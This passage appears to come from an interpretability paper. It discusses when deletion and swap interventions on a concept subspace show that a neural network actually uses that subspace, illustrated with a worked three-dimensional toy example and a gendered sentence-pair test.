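| Interference | Selectivity | Isolation | Stability |

The cause score appears twice because a swap succeeds only if the swapped-in part carries the attribute and the part left in place doesn't override it. Isolation also depends on both sides of the split. Canby and colleagues' completeness corresponds to leakage only when the edit deletes the concept.

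### Evidence that would establish use

Neither deletion nor swapping is enough on its own. The scrubbing experiments show that deletion can cause damage unrelated to the concept. Swapping can mislead because it can activate a part of the network that normally plays no role.

Suppose a concept z is +1 or −1 and a layer's activations are (z, 0, z). Later layers compute the score 1.5x₂ + x₃ and output its sign. Since x₂ is always 0, the output normally depends only on x₃. Suppose the proposed concept subspace is the line through (1, 1, 0). A probe can read z from it perfectly. If we take an input with z = −1 and replace its component along the line with the component from an input with z = +1, the activations change from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The score becomes 0.5, so the output flips, even though the network never used that line to represent z. Deleting the component along the line instead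 gives (z/2, −z/2, z) and a score of 0.25z, so the output stays correct for every input, which shows that the network doesn't need the line.

Showing convincingly that the network uses a subspace would require several results from that same subspace. Deleting it should reduce performance on tasks that depend on the concept to chance and leave other behaviour about the same. Deleting random directions with equal variance should have much less effect. Swapping the subspace's contents for those of a different concept value should produce the output that matches the new value, on inputs not used to find the subspace.

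The most demanding check would compare the swap with a real change to the input. For example, Khorasani and colleagues used pairs such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", which differ only in gender. After a swap in the first sentence, the model's probabilities for all the next words, not just "he" and "she", should closely match its probabilities for the second. If "she" became more likely but the other probabilities moved away from those for the second sentence, the swap would be changing something besides gender.
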